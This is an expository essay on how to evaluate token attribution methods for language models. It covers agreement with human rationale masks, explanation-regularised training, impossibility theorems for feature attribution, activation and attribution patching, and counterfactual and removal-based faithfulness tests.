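Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust reasoning the model never used. They think this may be the worst case, presumably because an implausible explanation would make the judge suspicious.

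Researchers have often judged attribution methods by how sensible the scores look. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which researchers compared three methods on the words "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review. They preferred their own method because only it scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person would read the phrase that way, but the classifier may not have used the words that way.

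### The hidden premises

Researchers usually infer directly from high scores on the marked tokens that the model relies on those tokens. This inference requires at least three premises that they rarely state.

One premise is that the attribution method is faithful. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that the model does or doesn't rely on the marked tokens. The method is faithful with probability $q$, and otherwise it simply favours words that people notice. A faithful method matches the mask only if the model relies on the marked tokens, while the other kind always matches. After a match, the probability that the model relies on them is

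$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,(1-q)}=\frac{1}{2-q}$$

If $q$ is 0.9, a match raises the probability of reliance from 0.5 to 0.91. If $q$ is 0.1, it rises only to 0.53. So a match is some evidence of reliance, but its strength depends on how much the researcher already trusted the method, and the match can't also be the reason for that trust. In this example, a match even lowers the probability that the method is faithful, from 0.5 to 0.33 if $q$ was 0.5, because the biased kind matches every time and the faithful kind only half the time.

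It is also hard to know what $q$ should be. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can directly observe how a model reaches a decision, so researchers test faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that these proxies disagree with one another.

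Another premise is that the mask is complete. A token that the annotators missed can matter more than all the marked ones yet barely lower the agreement. In a text of 100 tokens with five marked, an unmarked token at the top of an otherwise perfect ranking lowers AUROC only from 1 to 0.99.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, measured how much the unmarked words affect a prediction. They took the model's probability for a label on the full text and subtracted its probability on the marked words alone. If the unmarked words don't matter, the difference is zero. They tested four small transformers on six datasets. Overall, BERT's differences were positive, so the unmarked words supported its predictions, while ModernBERT's were negative. In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" gave a higher probability of a positive label than the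 whole sentence. The marked words alone are often ungrammatical, which may explain part of these differences. Still, human masks are unlikely to be complete for both models, since the rest of the text affected them in opposite directions.

The inference also assumes that no other token carries the same information. If the Martha sentence began "These pictures", either word would mark the subject as plural. Changing "pictures" to "picture" might then leave BERT's prediction at "do", even if integrated gradients gave "pictures" a high score. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of problem to an assumption behind all heat maps, that different parts of the input contribute independently. They list the assumption because researchers use it, and say they don't necessarily endorse it.

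### A reading test without the questions

Ju and colleagues ran an experiment to show how much a sensible-looking mask can differ from the tokens a model uses. They trained a BERT model on RACE, a reading test in which each item has a document, a question and four possible answers. The model answered 65.7% of the items correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model gave the same answer as before on 64.0% of the items, and in most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

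Any annotator would mark words in the question, since a person can't answer without it. Faithful scores for this model might be very small for those words, and would then match the mask poorly.

Two random choices among four answers would match only 25% of the time, so 64.0% is high. But the model changed its answer on more than a third of the items, so the question often did matter. The unchanged answers are also limited evidence that the model ignored the question, because it might use the question when it has one and still reach the same answer from the document and the options alone. The experiment gives good reason to doubt a mask on the question, but it can't identify the items on which the mask is wrong.

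Ju and colleagues accept that agreement with human annotations has some value. Most attribution methods never use those annotations, so when their scores resemble them, the resemblance probably comes from the model's own reasoning. This argument doesn't apply if the model was trained on the annotations. Ju and colleagues object to dismissing a method because it disagrees with people, and to ranking methods by how well they agree.

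### Training a classifier to match the mask

Some developers train a classifier on the labels and the human rationales together, hoping that it will learn to use the right words and so cope better with unfamiliar texts. This is called explanation regularisation. The training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong labels and the second penalises differences between the mask and the scores from one chosen attribution method. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

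Ferreira and colleagues asked whether such a classifier relies more on the marked words. They reasoned that if it does, other attribution methods should also agree better with the mask after training. If agreement improves only for the chosen method, the classifier has probably learned to lower the second term without changing how it classifies, which they call "hacking" the loss.

They took the film-review classifier on which rollout scored far below chance, a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on 6,920 sentences, and compared it with guided versions, using the same masks and six attribution methods. One of these methods, ALTI, measures how much each position contributes to the output of each attention step, then combines the layers much as rollout does. Another, DecompX, splits every hidden state into one vector per input token and carries these vectors through the whole network, including the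 feedforward parts. It can stop at the last hidden state or continue through the classification head, the small final network that produces the label.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 15 training runs, so 50 is chance. The constrained runs, described below, forced the second term close to its minimum.

| Scores compared with the mask | No guidance | Guided by top-layer attention | Constrained, top-layer attention | Constrained, rollout |
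|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX with classification head | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 76.9 |
| DecompX without it | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |

Training on top-layer attention raised that attention's AUROC from 35.6 to 78.6, but DecompX with the classification head went from 58.5 to 58.4, and rollout and gradient × input didn't improve either. Ferreira and colleagues plotted agreement layer by layer and found that it had changed only at the top layer. A developer who looked only at the AUROC for top-layer attention would miss this and conclude that the classifier had learned to rely on the marked words.

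ALTI is the exception, rising from 59.0 to 64.5. The classifier may have come to rely slightly more on the marked words. Or ALTI may have risen because it uses the top layer's attention, though rollout uses it too and stayed at 27.9.

The guided classifiers did somewhat better on unfamiliar reviews. On full-length film reviews, for example, the average F1 score rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mostly because fewer training runs went badly. Earlier researchers had credited such gains to greater reliance on the marked words, but Ferreira and colleagues found little sign of that reliance. Kamp and colleagues also trained attention to follow human masks in their study of unmarked words, and whether it helped varied with the task and the model.

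### Why top-layer attention is easy to satisfy

Attention in the top layer is a local score because it describes one step in one layer. By that layer, the model has already done most of its computation, including most of the context mixing.

Suppose a two-layer classifier labels a review that contains the word "dull" and the rating "3", and the mask marks only "dull". The classifier computes the label from the hidden state of [CLS], a special token at the start of the text. In the first layer, [CLS] attends only to "3", which determines the label. In the second layer, it attends only to "dull", but the information from "3" remains because each layer only adds to the hidden state. Top-layer attention therefore matches the mask perfectly, even though the label depends on the rating.

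Rollout is a global score because it combines all the layers. It counts half of each new hidden state as coming from the same position and half from attention. If the position of "dull" draws only on itself in the first layer, rollout assigns [CLS] a score of 0.5 for "dull", 0.25 for "3" and 0.25 for [CLS]. A loss on top-layer attention has nothing left to correct here, but a loss on rollout still penalises the 0.25 on "3", which the classifier can reduce only by changing its first layer.

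Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with gradients. Write $a_l$ for rollout's scores after layer $l$, which depend on the hidden states and on the scores from the layer below, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The gradient of $a_l$ then includes the term

$$\frac{\partial a_l}{\partial a_{l-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial a_{l-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

The second factor contains a similar term for the next layer down, and so on to the first layer. A loss on rollout therefore directly trains the attention in every layer. The gradient of top-layer attention has no such term. A loss on top-layer attention can still change the lower layers, but only through the hidden states that the top layer uses to compute the desired weights.

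### Forcing the whole classifier to follow the mask

Guiding the classifier through rollout hardly worked at first, though it should work better if global scores are harder to satisfy by a trick. With the ordinary combined loss, rollout's AUROC rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen their training settings for good classification, and the second term of the loss had little effect on the classifier.

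They then trained classifiers under a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{class}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L_{\text{expl}}\le b$$

To set the bound $b$, they trained models on the explanation term alone and chose a value near the lowest loss those models reached. Under this constraint, guidance through rollout improved all six methods, raising DecompX without the classification head from 57.5 to 81.3. Applying the same constraint to top-layer attention left DecompX slightly below its starting score, even though the attention itself reached 87.6.

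But classification worsened. With rollout guidance, F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on new sentences from the training dataset, and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other collections of reviews. Constraining gradient × input worsened classification more, lowering F1 on full-length film reviews from 91.0 to 75.8.

Most likely, the marked words leave out something the classifier needs, so an ordinary classifier uses other words as well. The constraint may also just make training harder. With gradient × input, only about one run in three reduced both losses. Ferreira and colleagues tested one pretrained model on one task, sentiment, so results on other tasks could differ.

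In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained attention on expert masks for a different task, spotting biased wording in news. They conclude that researchers should evaluate accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness separately. Their test of faithfulness replaces the expert-marked words with [MASK], restores the original activity of a few attention heads, and measures how much the classifier recovers its ability to tell biased sentences from unbiased ones. This can identify the heads that carry the effect of the marked words, but it can't detect reliance on unmarked words, because those never change.

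### When several methods move together

Someone who trusts agreement could reply that Ferreira and colleagues have shown how to use it properly. One method can mislead, but when the scores from several unlike methods all shift towards the mask, the simplest explanation is that the model relies more on the marked words. The constrained rollout runs seem to be an example.

The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the methods being different from one another. Attention, rollout, ALTI and DecompX all use the attention weights, so improvement in these four is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Gradient × input is the most different of the six methods, and its rise from 50.7 to 67.6 is probably the best single piece of evidence that the computation changed.

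Methods with different names can be the same method in practice. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared attribution methods, including the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the L2 norm, both of these methods had an average precision of 0.653 against human highlights, and removing the top-scoring words from either method lowered the predicted probability by 0.3158. This is probably because guided backpropagation alters the gradient only where a network uses ReLU, and BERT uses a different activation function. If both methods agreed with the mask, their agreement should therefore be counted as a single result.

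Shared biases, such as a preference for rare words, are harder to notice. Ferreira and colleagues' design offers some protection because it compares the same methods before and after training. A fixed preference for rare words would raise both figures, so it couldn't explain a change between them. But a bias that depends on the model could explain one, for example if training lengthens the vectors of the marked words, since several methods give longer vectors higher scores.

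The reply is harder to defend for the models that Ferreira and colleagues trained on the explanation term alone, which were never taught to classify sentiment. Yet after guidance through rollout, gradient × input reached 72.9, ALTI 88.2 and DecompX 83.3, all slightly higher than in the constrained classifiers. These models had learned to find the words that annotators mark, so their outputs may have depended on those words. But the outputs were not trained to express sentiment, so there was no sentiment decision for the words to influence. Even when all the methods agree and are correct, the marked words may not have the role that the researcher assumes.

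### Whether faithfulness and plausibility conflict

That agreement can mislead doesn't mean that plausible scores are usually unfaithful. Two studies measured both properties across a range of methods.

Zaman and Belinkov tested faithfulness by giving a multilingual model the same sentences in English and another language, matching up the words, and correlating the two sets of scores. They reasoned that a faithful method should explain similar inputs in similar ways. Their top results give little support to their conclusion that the most faithful and the most plausible methods differ. Gradient × input, reduced with the L2 norm, was the most faithful by this test with a correlation of 0.72, and its average precision of 0.651 was only 0.002 below the best. The two measures diverged much more for raw activations, which had a correlation of 0.70 but an average precision of 0.44. Raw activations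 score a word by the size of the numbers inside one layer, without using the prediction, so they can't show what the prediction relied on. Their high correlation suggests that consistency across translations isn't the same as faithfulness.

Lu and Ma (2024) are more hopeful in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, suggesting that developers can aim for both faithfulness and plausibility. They base this on a comparison of six attribution methods, which they applied to BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, requests to a voice assistant and newsgroup posts. Shapley values and LIME did best on tests that remove words and also overlapped most with the reference ranking.

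GPT-4 produced the reference ranking. Lu and Ma compared it with one researcher's rankings on 74 to 86 texts per model and dataset, and found rank correlations from 0.71 to 0.86. Their plausibility results therefore show agreement with a language model whose rankings resemble one person's.

The agreement was also weaker than the reported overlap suggests. Over whole texts, the methods' rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. Lu and Ma emphasized the four highest-ranked words, where Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% with GPT-4 on the reviews and the requests. But these texts averaged only seven to nine words. Two random sets of four words from a text of $n$ words overlap by $4/n$ on average, which is 54% for the average length of the reviews they used with BERT, so an overlap a little above 60% would be barely better than chance.

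Treated as an attribution method, GPT-4's ranking scored 0.58 on a test that removes the top-ranked words, using BERT on newsgroup posts. Shapley values (0.89) and LIME (0.69) scored higher, but attention weights (0.44) and gradient × input (0.27) scored well below it. GPT-4 had no access to BERT's computation and ranked the words by how important a person would find them, but BERT evidently depended on many of the same words.

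On simple tasks like these, human expectations seem to be a decent guide to what a model uses, so attribution scores that match a human mask will often identify tokens the model relies on. But developers usually want an explanation because they suspect that a model has learned something nobody expected. A method that tends to reproduce human expectations will miss those cases and still agree closely with the mask.

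## The view that only changing the input shows reliance

Asking whether BERT relies on "pictures" in the Martha sentence means asking what BERT would predict if that word were different. The most direct way to find out is to change the word and run BERT again. On the strictest of the three views, this is the only way, and even complete agreement between attribution scores and a position mask cannot replace it.

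Suppose integrated gradients give "pictures" the highest score, but BERT still predicts "do" when the sentence begins "The picture of Martha". Few researchers would still claim that BERT gets the verb's number from that noun. If they would trust the experiment whenever it contradicts the scores, it is hard to see what the scores add when the two agree.

Even the best evidence for trusting agreement came partly from changing inputs. Eshuijs and colleagues knew that GPT-2 relied on the planted actors' names because swapping the names changed its answers. They also computed attribution scores, but the swaps had already shown this reliance.

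This view is compatible with some attribution methods. A leave-one-out score, for example, measures how much the model's output changes when a researcher removes a token, so computing it is a small experiment. Proponents object to predicting the effect of one change from a score that measures something else.

### A limit on what scores can reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) formalized this objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They use a hypothesis test to study what someone can learn about a model from its attribution scores alone. The test starts with a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether its output would rise if one input feature rose slightly. A decision rule then maps the scores to an answer, possibly with some randomness.

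The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes for the least favourable model where yes is right. Its specificity is the probability that it answers no for the least favourable model where no is right. A rule that ignores the scores and answers yes with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which add up to 1. A useful rule needs a sum greater than 1.

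Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can, under certain conditions:

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

The attribution method has to be linear, and it has to be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. The proof uses linearity for models whose output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, so that we can work out each feature's score from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

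The other condition is that the possible models form a "moderately rich" class. Roughly, a model must be able to behave in any chosen way near the input and still be adjustable further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition, but straight-line models fail it because the total rise and the distance from the baseline determine their slope.

We can see why the result holds by comparing two models of a single feature. Near the actual input, one model's output rises with the feature, while the other's stays flat. Further from the input, we can adjust both functions until the total change from baseline to input is the same. By completeness, the feature then has the same score in both models. With more features, we can add up functions like these and use linearity to match the scores one by one.

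The decision rule now receives identical scores from two models, although the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other. If it returns yes with probability $p$ for one model, it does the same for the other. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$.

This argument holds whatever the rule does with the scores, because two identical lists of scores give identical results. The rule could rank the scores, take their absolute values or compute their AUROC against a position mask. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the theorem to groups of features, which matters for masks with several 1s.

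The theorem applies to some common uses of attribution. One is identifying spurious features, which are features a model shouldn't depend on. Another is algorithmic recourse, where someone whose loan application a model rejected wants to know what to change to get approved.

### Three functions with the same score

The functions $x$, $\min(2x,1)$ and $4x-3x^2$ all equal 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. With one variable and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give the function's total change from the baseline, so all three functions get a score of 1 at $x=1$.

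| | $x$ | $\min(2x,1)$ | $4x-3x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients at $x=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at $x=1$ | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Output at $x=0.9$ | 0.9 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Output at $x=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Just below $x=1$, the first function is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling. Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.9 therefore lowers the first function's output, leaves the second's unchanged and raises the third's. The score is 1 in all three cases, so we can't use it to predict how the output will change.

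But the same score is exactly right about a different change. Moving $x$ from 1 to the baseline lowers the output by 1 for every function in the table. The score fails here only as an answer to a question about small changes. (With several tokens, even the question about the baseline can go wrong for a single token, because integrated gradients then divide the total among all of them.)

Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients, by contrast, succeed when the change is small enough, and the slopes in the table give the right direction for a tiny step. They poorly predict the effect of moving from 1 to 0. For $4x-3x^2$, the slope of −2 predicts that the output will rise by 2, but it falls by 1.

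Researchers usually ask a slightly different question about text than either of these. Replacing "pictures" with "picture" is more than a tiny step, and it doesn't end at the baseline. The main theorem also assumes inputs that can vary continuously, while text is made of tokens from a fixed set. Embeddings can vary continuously, though, and integrated gradients varies them that way.

It is easy to construct the same difficulty with words. Suppose the baseline replaces only "pictures" with [MASK], and the logit for "do" minus the logit for "does" is 3 for the real sentence and 0 for the baseline. By completeness, "pictures" gets the full score of 3. Integrated gradients evaluates the model along a straight line between the embeddings of [MASK] and "pictures", and the embedding of "picture" is almost certainly not on that line. With "picture" as the input, one model might have a logit difference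 of −3 and switch to "does". Another might still have a difference of 3, because its output depends on a noun being there but not on whether the noun is singular or plural. If the two models behave identically along the line, "pictures" gets the same score in both.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that complete and linear methods can fail on some models, but not that they fail on every trained transformer. Training doesn't select BERT's weights to mislead a decision rule, and it may make some of the functions in the proof very unlikely. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, but on tabular data and images, so their results don't show how often the problem occurs in text.

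This gives the defenders of agreement a good reply. Zhou and colleagues recommend dry runs, in which a developer trains a model on a known cue and checks the scores, to learn about the models that training actually produces. If high scores and reliance nearly always occur together in those models, a decision rule based on the scores can do much better than guessing. The theorem shows only that trust in the scores must be based on such evidence, because completeness and linearity don't justify it.

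The theorem doesn't apply to several methods. The gradient's L2 norm, which did best on BERT in the planted-token tests, isn't complete, and neither are leave-one-out scores. These methods may still be unreliable.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that researchers first define the question they want to answer about the model (the end task), then run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. They find that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

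It isn't always cheap. The number of evaluations needed depends heavily on how precise the answer has to be. For example, a researcher might want to know what share of random replacements for a word would change a model's answer. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), estimating this share to within $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence takes at most

$$n=\frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

evaluations, which is about 18,400 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ but only 185 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Many questions about text need far fewer. To find out whether BERT switches to "does" when "pictures" becomes "picture", a researcher needs two forward passes.

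A researcher can use a position mask to test reliance by changing the marked tokens and recording how much the output changes, then doing the same for similar unmarked tokens. The unmarked tokens provide a comparison, since changing almost any word may affect the output a little. If the model relies especially on the marked tokens, changing them should have a larger effect than a similar change elsewhere.

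"Martha" has no natural plural, so we use the sentence "The pictures of the teacher [MASK] not disgust Anne." The marked noun is "pictures", and "teacher" can serve as its match because it can also be made plural. The table gives invented values for the logit for "do" minus the logit for "does" in all four versions of the sentence.

| | teacher | teachers |
|---|---|---|
| pictures | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| picture | −2.5 | −1.0 |

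Changing "pictures" to "picture" in the original sentence lowers the difference by 5.5, which reduces the probability of "do" from 0.95 to 0.08. Changing "teacher" to "teachers" changes the difference by only 0.4. A model with these results relies mainly on the number of the right noun.

In the fourth version, where the subject is singular, making "teacher" plural raises the difference by 1.5 instead of 0.4. The model therefore also uses the wrong noun to some extent, and more so when the subject no longer favours "do". A researcher who changed only one word at a time would have underestimated this.

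For a collection of $P$ prompts, the comparison is

$$D=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Big(\big|f(x_p)-f(x_p^{\text{marked}})\big|-\big|f(x_p)-f(x_p^{\text{matched}})\big|\Big)$$

where $x_p^{\text{marked}}$ is prompt $p$ with its marked tokens changed and $x_p^{\text{matched}}$ is the same prompt with an equal number of matched tokens changed instead. If a mask has several 1s, the researcher should change those tokens together as well as separately, in case one makes up for another. Testing the marked tokens together takes three forward passes per prompt, or 1,500 for 500 prompts, and doesn't require any attribution scores.

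Researchers should report the two average effects as well as $D$. A $D$ near zero could mean that the model does not rely on the marked tokens, or that it relies just as much on the matched ones, in which case the mask is incomplete.

The result also depends on which change the researcher makes. Replacing "pictures" with "picture" tests reliance on the noun's number, while replacing it with "paintings" tests something else, and a model could be sensitive to one and not the other. People who insist on changing the input therefore measure reliance on particular information, not reliance in general, and have to specify what that information is. I think this is an advantage, because an attribution score alone leaves the same choice unstated.

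### Scores as a way to choose what to test

Defenders of attribution can accept all of this and still use the scores, because a prompt may have thousands of tokens and testing each one takes a lot of compute. *AttriBoT* (2024) explains that in GPT-style models, a program can reuse its computations for the text before the removed piece, since later tokens don't affect them. With pieces of equal length, this saves about half the work of processing the context, but the number of tests stays the same.

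A gradient can estimate all the effects at once. If $x'_i$ is the embedding of the replacement for token $i$, the estimated change in output is

$$(x'_i-x_i)\cdot g_i$$

One backward pass gives every $g_i$, so the researcher can estimate thousands of swaps and then test only the most promising ones. Gradient × input is the same estimate with the sign flipped and a vector of zeros as the replacement.

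The best evidence on how well such screening works comes from research on the internal parts of models, not on input tokens. Activation patching replaces the activity of one part with its activity on a contrasting prompt and measures the effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates that effect from a gradient. According to *AtP\** (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every part on a pair of prompts. *Weight Patching* (2026) screens changes to a model's weights in a similar way and reserves exact tests for the top candidates.

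*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated and measured effects of connections between parts of a model and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The estimates tended to be about twice as large as the measured effects. In the outlier the paper examines, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total effect.

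The accuracy of attribution patching still varies a great deal. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested it on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to nine billion parameters. For the five parts with the largest real effects, the average error varied from about 7% to 69% of the range of real effects.

For screening, the ranking matters more than the exact values. Underestimating an effect is worse than overestimating it, because the exact test will correct an overestimate, but an underestimate may mean the researcher never runs the test. Zhang and Wang give the example of an attention head in GPT-2 that had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked 27th by gradient, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 would have missed it.

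Their remedy adds a second-order term to the estimate. If $\delta$ is the change in a part's activity, $\nabla M$ the gradient of the output and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, the new estimate is

$$\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

This moved the head from 27th to 12th. The three functions show when the correction helps. For $4x-3x^2$, moving from 1 to 0 gives a first-order estimate of +2 and a correction of −3, which sum to the true change of −1. For $\min(2x,1)$, both terms are 0 at $x=1$, so the corrected estimate still misses the fall of 1. The correction can also increase the error, as it did from 22% to 47% on one task with a small model called Pythia. Splitting the change into five steps lowered the error to 18%.

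Exact tests can also help correct the untested estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) had a budget of 256 exact tests per layer, which covered only 1% of the neurons in the largest model they studied. Using every test on the largest estimates already worked well, and on Gemma-2-9B it found nearly all of the ten largest effects. They lowered the average error on that model by a further 17% to 26% by also testing a representative sample and shifting every untested estimate by the sample's median error.

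The sample had to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the largest estimates instead, the average error went up in eight of nine settings. The number of tests needed also depended on the task. Checking the largest estimates brought the total error on Gemma-2-9B below 1% of the total effect after 32 tests per layer for subject–verb agreement, but took 5,664 for completing factual statements.

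If token scores behave similarly, they are sound for screening, but that gives little reason to compare them with a mask. The mask already lists the tokens to test, so a researcher can change those directly. Scores are more useful for finding important tokens that the mask leaves out.

In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with ten marked, the researcher could test the marked tokens, then the 50 unmarked tokens with the highest scores, and then a random 60 of the remaining 940. If none of the 60 has a noticeable effect, the researcher can be fairly confident that at most about 5% of the 940 would have one if changed alone. That could still be 47 tokens, nearly five times as many as the mask contains.

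## Whether removing a token is a fair test

Swapping "pictures" for "picture" is a clean test of reliance because both versions of the Martha sentence are ordinary English. Researchers usually make a cruder change by deleting the token or replacing it with a placeholder. They use the result both as an attribution score and as the standard for judging gradient-based scores. You et al., for example, judge relevance propagation by how well it correlates with leave-one-out scores, because those depend only on the model's outputs, not on how the network computes them.

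Removing a token takes away the information it carries, but it can also make the input unlike normal text. Deleting "pictures" leaves "The of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", which no longer shows that the subject is plural and is no longer a sentence. If BERT becomes less confident in "do", either change could be the cause. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data, and the model's response to such an input may have little to do with how it handles normal text.

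*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) traces this worry to Hooker and colleagues, who asked in 2019 whether removal tests measure the information in the removed tokens or only how well a model copes with unnatural inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which erases the highest-scoring parts of the inputs, retrains the model on the damaged data and then measures its accuracy. Retraining makes the damaged inputs familiar to the model.

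Retraining takes a lot of compute and produces a different model. Suppose a classifier relies on "dull" in reviews that also call the acting "wooden". If we erase "dull" and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use "wooden" instead, so accuracy may not fall. ROAR shows whether the rest of the text could replace the erased tokens, which is more a property of the data than of the original model.

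Hase and colleagues made a related objection in 2021. People expect attribution scores to show which features the model learned from its training data, but scores computed on out-of-distribution inputs partly reflect how the model happens to respond to text it wasn't trained to handle.

### Replacing tokens with natural text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh wanted to remove information but keep the text natural, so they trained a second language model, called the editor, to fill gaps. They hid 5% to 50% of the tokens in each training text and trained the editor to reproduce the original from the remaining text and its label, such as "positive". When the editor receives a different label, it tends to fill the gaps with words that suit that label.

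One test of an attribution method hides the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and has an editor rewrite the text towards the classifier's second-choice label. If the classifier's answer stays the same, the test is repeated with 20% of tokens hidden, then 30%, and so on up to 50%. A method counts as more faithful if the answer changes after fewer replacements.

They used three editors: two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The classifier was Gemma-2b, a small GPT-style model from Google. They tested a version fine-tuned for each task and Google's off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions. For comparison, they tried four cruder alternatives: erasing the tokens, replacing them with an unknown-word token, replacing them with a mask token, and leaving the text unchanged but setting the attention to those tokens to zero.

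To measure how unnatural the altered texts were, they computed each text's probability under Gemma. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of altered film-review sentences that were out-of-distribution, with the lowest and highest values for three attribution methods.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
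|---|---|---|
| Editor: Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.7–1.3 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Editor: Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.4–0.9 | 1.3–2.6 |
| Editor: GPT-J | 0.7–2.0 | 6.4–10.9 |
| Erasing | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Zeroed attention | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |

Almost every text with placeholders was abnormal under the instruction-tuned model, while the editors' texts were nearly as probable as the originals. For the fine-tuned model, every replacement seems harmless, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to damaged text. The figures may exaggerate this resilience. By definition, about 1% of untouched sentences cross the threshold for abnormality, yet sentences full of mask tokens cross it less often, which is odd. Fine-tuning may have made Gemma's probabilities a poor guide to whether a text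 is natural.

The rankings of the attribution methods are better evidence. For each text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods by how many tokens each required them to replace, then correlated the rankings from different kinds of replacement. With the fine-tuned model, all seven replacements gave similar rankings. With the instruction-tuned model, the three editors still gave similar rankings, but the rankings from the cruder replacements differed from the editors' and from each other. A researcher who tested that model by erasing tokens could therefore prefer a different attribution method from a researcher who used mask tokens.

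This is a good reason to distrust crude removal on a chatbot, but agreement among the editors doesn't prove they are right, because all three were trained on the same gap-filling task and may share biases. Their average results on the news articles also varied. With GPT-J as the editor, KernelSHAP needed the fewest replacements in the instruction-tuned model, but with the smaller Pythia it came fifth out of seven, behind choosing tokens at random.

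An editor can also change the classifier's answer without replacing any word the classifier relied on. If a review begins "This film" and the editor changes "film" to "disaster", the answer may well flip, even though "film" had no effect on the original prediction. The test therefore finds positions where a new word can change the answer, which may not be the positions whose original words supported it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention the similar risk that the editor may exploit shortcuts the classifier has learned.

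Comparing the methods with random choices gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With the smaller Pythia editor and the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm needed 33% of the tokens on film-review sentences, while a random choice needed 45%. Integrated gradients needed 46%, no better than random, though Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed them with only five points on the path and a zero baseline. With the same editor and the instruction-tuned model, the best method needed 41%, compared with 45% for a random choice.

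The best method was erasure, which scores a token by blanking it out. Its scores came from damaged text but did slightly better than the others when the test used natural text, so out-of-distribution inputs can evidently still give useful scores.

### Comparing removal scores between models

Natural replacements don't remove another problem, which affects researchers who use removal tests to compare models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, examine the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a common summary of these tests. The researcher removes all $N$ tokens one after another in the order $r_1,\dots,r_N$, without putting any back, and averages the fall in output over the steps:

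$$\text{AOPC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus r_1,\dots,r_i})\big]$$

When we remove the highest-scoring tokens first, a large AOPC is supposed to show that the scores are faithful, but the largest AOPC that any removal order can reach depends on the model. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with four functions of four features, where a feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. All four functions output 1 on the full input.

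| Function | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1\text{ or }x_2)+0.3(x_3\text{ or }x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1\text{ and }x_2)+0.3(x_3\text{ and }x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

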